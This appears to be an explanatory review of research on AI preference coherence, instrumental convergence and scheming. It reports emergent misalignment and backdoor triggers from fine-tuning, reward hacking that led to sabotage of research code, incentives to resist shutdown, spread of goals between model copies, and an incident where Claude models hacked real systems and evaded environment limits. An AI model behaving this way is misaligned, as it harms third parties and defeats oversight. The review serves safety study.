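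Context can also affect a model's judgments about someone else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical estimates of a described person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. No single utility function reproduced the answers well. Because the estimates were about another person, the inconsistency may reflect poor numerical judgment and need not involve the models' own values.

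### Several rankings in one model

A model may also contradict itself when the format stays the same. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that some contradictions come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Imagine a model that uses one of three rankings at random each time it answers:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
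- C, then A, then B

Each ranking is consistent, but over many answers A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A researcher who saw only the totals would see circular preferences.

To test whether the inconsistency was more than noise, they used a rule that any single ranking must obey if every option is subject to the same kind of noise. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. They had seven models choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the longer-lived of two isotopes, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. In nearly every case, the models broke the rule more than a single ranking would allow, even when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male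 executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The rule is slightly too strict as a test of the fits in *Utility Engineering*, which allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only the last is noisy, with a standard deviation of 10. The first always beats the second but beats the third only 58% of the time, which breaks the rule even though the model has one ranking. A full circle like the one in gpt-oss-20b is stronger evidence, because in the paper's fits the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time.

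In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ranking. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 in Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 in DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.57 for answers collected from people. The higher figures are less reliable because, in tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

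A model that uses several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also used several rankings for the size of American cities. Two of them put Denver third and the most common one put it 41st, when it is 19th. Chawla and colleagues accept that on factual questions the mixture of rankings reflects confusion about particular items. They also don't identify any cue that determines which ranking the model uses. Without such a cue, the rankings are more like unpredictable moods than standards tied to contexts.

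Their results conflict less than they seem to with the low rate of circles in *Utility Engineering*. Their models were mostly small or medium-sized, and they compared items of one kind, such as two jokes. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* were much more varied, which would have made many of the comparisons easy. Gemma 4 31B, the newer and larger of the two Gemma models they tested, did use a single ranking for the runaway car but about three for jokes.

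### From choosing to acting

Zhou and Ackerman found that models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly, and this held for all 28 combinations of model and type of task. Consequences did affect the work in one case, when success would fund something plainly harmful. Judges then preferred the result over work done with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. The models seem to have learned to hold back from harmful causes in general, without learning to try harder for whatever they prefer.

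*Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, reports that how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Both results could be right, because persistence in a multi-step task is a different measure from the quality of a single piece of writing. Together they suggest that whether a preference influences a model's behaviour depends on the kind of task.

### Randomness and the "hot mess"

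If a model's behaviour varied enough from one run to the next, it might not pursue any goal consistently even in a single context. This concern goes back to a 2023 survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. One group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

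Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The measure, called error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

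Suppose a program written by a model passes a test in 80% of runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16. The error is their sum, 0.2, so error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is 0.8. For any single test scored this way, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes in 10% of runs scores 0.1, so on that test the worse model looks more coherent.

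Over many tests, the measure depends on how the failures are spread across the tests. A model that always passes half the tests and always fails the rest scores 0, while a model that passes each test half the time scores 0.5, although both fail equally often.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same, but errors in the longer attempts were more scattered. Another critic of the paper points out that a long argument can plausibly reach more of the possible answers than a short one, which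 could produce this pattern in any model.

The effect of model size varied. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were just as scattered or slightly more so. In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the size of these networks increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error.

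Averaging several attempts makes answers more consistent, because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias and variance each account for half the error in one attempt, averaging four attempts cuts error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 0.5 to 0.2. Agents that act in the world often can't average attempts, since they may be unable to undo the first one.

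### Why scattered errors are not scattered goals

The "Hot Mess" paper concludes that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The forum writer RobertM disputes this in a post titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that a model with almost no errors could have very high error-incoherence if the few that remain are random, and that this would not be evidence that it lacks goals, while a rock is perfectly coherent by the same measure. He also argues that most of the experiments found larger models to be at least as coherent as smaller ones, and that a small network's failure to reach the lowest point shows a lack of ability rather than a different aim.

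In the comments, someone involved in the research agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially the alignment of superintelligent systems. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues note that the method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

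The criticism is right that randomness doesn't show whether a model has one goal, several or none. A chess program that chooses at random among good openings varies its play but always aims for checkmate. The trading agents that pursued profit under one prompt and low emissions under another could have shown no variance across repetitions of either prompt. The finding about long reasoning still matters for predicting accidents, although the models date from 2025 and agents have since become much better at long tasks. In some of the tests, each repetition also used different worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes some sensitivity to context.

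### Traits that spread and traits that stay put

The studies of preferences mostly examine models as their developers released them. Other experiments change a model's behaviour in one setting and look for effects elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. On a selected set, it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training "emergent misalignment".

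Training on the same flawed code had no such effect when the user in each example asked for it for a computer security class. The model evidently learned something about the kind of assistant that would put flaws in code without saying so, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. OpenAI reported in 2026 that good behaviour can also spread, after finding that narrow training in beneficial traits changed a model's behaviour in many domains.

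Such results count against the idea that a model has separate standards for each context, but traits learned in one context spread unevenly to others. The model trained on flawed code gave harmful answers more often when Betley and colleagues asked it to reply in a format that looked like code. When they trained another copy to write flawed code only after a particular trigger phrase, it gave harmful answers on other subjects only when the phrase was present.

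Safety training can create a boundary of this kind by accident. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research code. The researchers then gave it standard safety training based on chat conversations. It behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

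A chat-only evaluation would have missed the problem. The researchers found that more varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating or permitting it through inoculation prompting. This suggests that the boundary came from the narrow range of the safety training and was not a fixed feature of how the model stores its values.

### How well the description fits

Current models only partly fit the description "coherent within contexts but inconsistent across them." The description is most accurate for large models' exchange rates, meaning how much of one good they will give up for another. A single utility function predicts most of these models' choices within one format, but their exchange rates can change with the task. Like people, the models mostly keep their broad priorities when the context changes, so "inconsistent" is too strong a word for their preferences as a whole.

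Language models are sometimes incoherent even within a single context. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices became less consistent when Chen and colleagues reworded the prices, and several newer models have circular preferences even when the wording is fixed. The boundaries between contexts aren't fixed either. Training on flawed code can affect conversations about unrelated subjects, while safety training in conversations can fail to affect programming work. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's values in one setting will carry over to another, or that a problem in one setting will stay there.

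## Which predictions about utility maximisers carry over

Theorists expected utility maximisers to share certain habits whatever their aims. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted for any efficient goal-directed system, which would try to become more efficient, prevent changes to its goal, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that a few instrumental goals, pursued as means to other goals, would serve a wide range of final goals. Writers on AI safety also predict that a system may behave well during training to gain power afterwards. Some of these predictions could hold for a system whose goal lasts only for a day's work, but others require a goal that links one context to another.

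### An agent with a new objective every day

Suppose an AI agent works for a different bakery each day, and each day's instructions set its whole objective. On Monday it has to find the cheapest flour for one bakery, and on Tuesday it has to win customers for a rival. It plans well within each day, but at midnight it stops pursuing the old objective, so it has no global objective.

The agent still has a reason to gather resources. If it has a 60% chance of finishing Monday's search with one server and an 80% chance with two, it will want the second server. Its goal only has to last from when it gets the server until it finishes using it. A server that arrives on Tuesday can't help with Monday's objective, so the agent has no reason to stockpile them. This limit is weaker if the job could use almost any amount of computing power, as a hard maths problem might, or if every day's objective requires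 the same thing, such as money.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the agent's goal also gives it a reason to avoid interruption. If the goal takes time to reach, shutting the agent down too early makes success less likely. If the operator might switch the agent off at noon on Monday, before the search is finished, preventing this would serve Monday's objective. Once the agent has delivered the results, it has no reason to object to being switched off.

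An agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise distinguishes what serves one goal from what serves an agent's whole set of goals.

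Suppose an agent values finishing the flour search at 10 and disobeying its operator at -5. If there is a 20% chance of shutdown, preventing it is worth 2, so the agent obeys. If the chance is 60%, preventing it is worth 6, so the agent resists. A goal that lasts only as long as the task is therefore enough to create an incentive to resist shutdown, but the agent's other values in that context determine whether it acts on that incentive.

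### Choice rules other than maximisation

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the tendency to keep options open doesn't depend on maximising utility. One of their examples comes from Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. In a simplified version, going left leads to a ghost and death, while going right lets the player reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings:

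| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

A maximiser goes right in four of the six cases. Turner and other colleagues had already proved a general result of this kind for agents that choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimal choice with a weaker condition called retargetability. They consider any rule that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. The rule is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B in n ways if each setting that makes it favour A has n rearrangements that make it favour B, and no two of these rearranged settings are the same. It follows that, among all the rearrangements of any setting,

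number favouring B ≥ n × number favouring A

In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. A rule that ignores the utilities and picks one of the three endings at random also meets the condition, and it survives two thirds of the time. A rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1 meets the condition too. A rule that always goes to the ghost doesn't meet it, because no change of setting would redirect it.

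Agents with context-bound coherence can meet the condition too. The theorem applies to one kind of decision at a time and doesn't require the agent to have the same utilities elsewhere. The trading agents that bought different stocks when researchers changed their assigned goal were retargetable within that task.

Having several objectives can make an agent more likely to seek survival in at least one context. Suppose an agent faces the Pac-Man choice in three contexts, and each row of the table is equally likely. If it uses the same row throughout, it has a 67% chance of avoiding the ghost every time and a 33% chance of never avoiding it. If it draws a new row for each context, it has only a 30% chance of avoiding the ghost every time, but a 96% chance of doing so at least once. A developer who tested the agent in one context could easily misjudge how it would behave in the others.

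Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the agent it produces. They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with treasure spread over many rooms. DQN, an early learning method, could not train an agent to leave the first room, so changing which treasures earned rewards could not send the agent elsewhere. Go-Explore, which explores much better, probably could be redirected this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, but acknowledge that their results don't prove that developers will build AI that seeks power over people.

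The theorem counts possible settings, but developers don't choose them at random. Thorstad objects that an agent that most wants to be switched off will act on the values it has, regardless of what a version with rearranged values would do. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can count sheep forever but never leave. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most settings would send the agent to Dreamland. If so, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If a sensible agent would instead regard Dreamland's states as much the same, then the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour.

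The second possibility is more damaging to the theorem's use as a forecast. The number of outcomes depends on how finely someone describes them, just as the fruit trader's school apples and market apples could count as one good or two. Turner and Tadepalli have shown that agents can seek power without being utility maximisers, but their result doesn't give the probability that a trained agent will seek power.

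### Systems that push towards a goal only sometimes

Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards goals without maximising utility. They range from an ordinary thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Near the thermostat end of this range, Grace imagines a robot that runs on a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so. It would also let someone switch it off, unless one of its rules happened to prevent it.

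Changing how much a tidy house is worth would not retarget such a robot, because none of its rules depend on that value. Its manufacturer might still be able to retarget the process that writes the rules.

Grace expects the market to favour AI systems that are not full utility maximisers. If maximisers tend to cause harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to want less single-minded systems. Employers, for example, often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. An AI system that works to make Walmart profitable might forecast demand and plan strategy without ever considering using nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains.

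Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already addresses Grace's objections, or that they disappear if the argument for AI risk is stated slightly differently. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* also says that superhuman AI will likely be goal-directed, have bad goals and be able to overpower humanity. Also, even if most developers build mild systems, one developer could still build a more zealous system.

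Grace's robot is also a poor model of today's agents, which can find new ways around obstacles during long tasks. But an agent can be good at searching without searching widely. It can search hard for a way to repair a program, for example, without searching equally hard for more servers or for a way to avoid shutdown. A business has more reason to pay for skill at the assigned job than for resourcefulness at everything else.

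### Goals that outlast the task

The third prediction is that an agent will protect its present goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists this among the commonly proposed instrumental goals. Whether the bakery agent has a reason to do so depends on when the operator changes its objective. If the operator gives it a different objective at noon on Monday, the flour search will stop, so the agent has a reason to resist. If the operator plans to retrain it on Monday night, the agent would have a reason to resist only if its goal concerned later contexts, and Monday's objective places no value on what happens afterwards.

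Behaving well now to gain an advantage later requires the same kind of link. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "scheming" for a model that seeks high reward during training so that it, or other AI systems, will have more power later. Carlsmith identifies three requirements:

- The model understands that it is in training and knows what the training rewards.
- It cares about what happens after the episode, the period over which training directly pressures the model to consider the consequences of its actions.
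- It believes that seeking reward now will serve this longer-term goal by giving AI systems more power.

A model that pursues only reward in the current episode lacks the second requirement. It can still deceive people. In a month-long episode, it might even support an attempt to seize control of the reward process if that would increase its reward within the month. But it has no reason to give up reward now to gain power next year.

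But scheming doesn't require a global objective. The bookkeeper wants money in both her rooms, so she could be honest with a client at the office for months to get access to an account that she plans to empty from home. Her exchange rates can differ between the rooms as long as the same goal is active both where she behaves well and where she collects the benefit. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* is right that the goal would have to survive attempts to change it, but goes too far in suggesting that deceptive alignment (another name for scheming) needs an extremely coherent agent.

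The value of scheming depends on how many contexts the goal covers. Suppose good behaviour in training sets back a model's long-term goal by 1 unit, while gaining power later would advance it by 10. If the goal has a 50% chance of surviving training and the model then has a 40% chance of gaining power, the expected benefit of scheming is 2, which outweighs the loss of 1. If the goal is active in only a quarter of the contexts where a chance of power might arise, the expected benefit falls to 0.5 and scheming is no longer worthwhile.

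Carlsmith also doubts that scheming would reliably protect a goal. Training keeps changing the network even while the model behaves well. Many different goals would motivate the same good behaviour, so training might do nothing to stop the model's goal from drifting.

A further obstacle is that a model's values and skills may not be separable. Carlsmith compares two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Fred loves the work, while Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Bob would probably do the job worse, because compassion and disgust would keep getting in the way. If a model is similarly a tangle of local habits and desires, as shard theory suggests, pretending to have other values could reduce its reward. It would also have to be ready to abandon its good habits when it got a chance at power, so those habits couldn't be fixed reflexes. Carlsmith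 suspects that scheming requires somewhat more goal-directedness than other ways of doing well in training, but doesn't insist on this.

In 2023 Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a model somewhat better than humans would scheme if it were trained with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He assumed the model would be coherently goal-directed and aware of its situation, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to an agent whose goals change with context.

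Developers might try to give a model a goal that extends beyond the episode. For example, a company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year to reward each attempt, so it might reward actions that look likely to lead to long-term profit. Carlsmith warns that the people judging these actions may be unable to tell which of several long-term goals they are teaching the model.

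### Harm from pursuing a single task

An agent can do serious damage without any such link. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information, and each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

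Anthropic identified two problems, which were recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete the task, and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. In the most serious case, a model released harmful software that real organisations installed. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, it kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it usually continued in reruns.

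Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide evidence. One would expect this from an agent that pursues resources and gets around barriers to complete a single task. The model in the most serious case looked for money and accounts it needed for its next step, but Anthropic reports no sign that it tried to secure power for later use.

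Even without concealment, the models may not have been fully candid. In the most serious case, the model admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Analysis of its internal activity also gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed. Anthropic had not yet studied the fourth incident as closely as the others.

The incidents also show that a trait can extend across contexts without being a goal. In Anthropic's tests of the same model on simulated software and data engineering tasks, the model tried to get past the limits of its working environment in about 60% of runs, compared with 15% and 0% for two newer models. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning was less severe in a version given more varied alignment training, which included impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. Training can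 therefore reduce recklessness, at least in tests, without giving the model a new long-term objective.

### How one context's goal could spread

Goals that end with each task have some safety advantages. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that models that want only to do well on their current task are usually easy to satisfy and have little reason to help one another. They also tend to reveal their misbehaviour, because they have little to gain by waiting for a better opportunity. But these advantages may not last, since a model's goals could change while it is in use.

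The danger begins if one running copy of a model adopts an ambitious long-term goal. This might happen by chance, because someone gives it an ambitious task, or because a model that wants reward realises that nobody is giving any and reconsiders what it wants. The copy could then pass the goal on through memory files, messages, shared code or later training. It would have a reason to recruit other copies, and those that care only about their current tasks would have little reason to resist having their goals replaced.

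Even a very rare change could matter in a widely used system. If one run in a million produces an ambitious goal and a company makes a million runs a day, there is about a 63% chance of at least one such run on any given day. How far the goal then spreads depends on how many other runs each affected run converts. If the average is 0.5, the goal will reach an average of two runs, including the first, before dying out. If it is 0.9, the goal will reach an average of ten. Above 1, the goal could keep spreading.

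Nobody has shown that the average for ambitious goals is close to 1. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative and describes this route to catastrophe as the most plausible among implausible options, at least for AI systems that companies use internally. As an example of a trait spreading through shared text, it cites an episode in which xAI's Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. This gives the argument some support, though repeating a name is much easier than adopting a plan. In the experiments on inherited goal drift, some models continued another agent's mistaken investments, while GPT-5.1 corrected them.

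The lack of loyalty between copies can also hinder the spread of a goal, because a copy that earns reward for reporting misbehaviour has no reason to protect a recruiter. But a recruiter could offer it a larger reward for keeping quiet. Redwood Research proposes testing how far a goal can spread by letting a team of testers control a small share of a model's actions and seeing whether they can cause a failure elsewhere. It also recommends limiting the channels copies can use to exchange messages that people can't read.

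An agent with no fixed goal could also build a successor that has one. One commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* expects AI systems with only weak coherence, rather than people, to build the first strong optimisers. For example, the bakery agent's task on Tuesday might be to build a system that will maximise the bakery's profit indefinitely. The agent's own objective would end when it delivered the system, but the system would continue to maximise profit.

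For an agent with a short-term objective to build a successor with a lasting goal, it would need to know how, and someone would have to assign the task or fail to notice the work. An agent whose objective ends at midnight has no reason to give its successor a secret goal of its own. A lasting goal is more likely to come from the agent's instructions, which people can read before the work begins.
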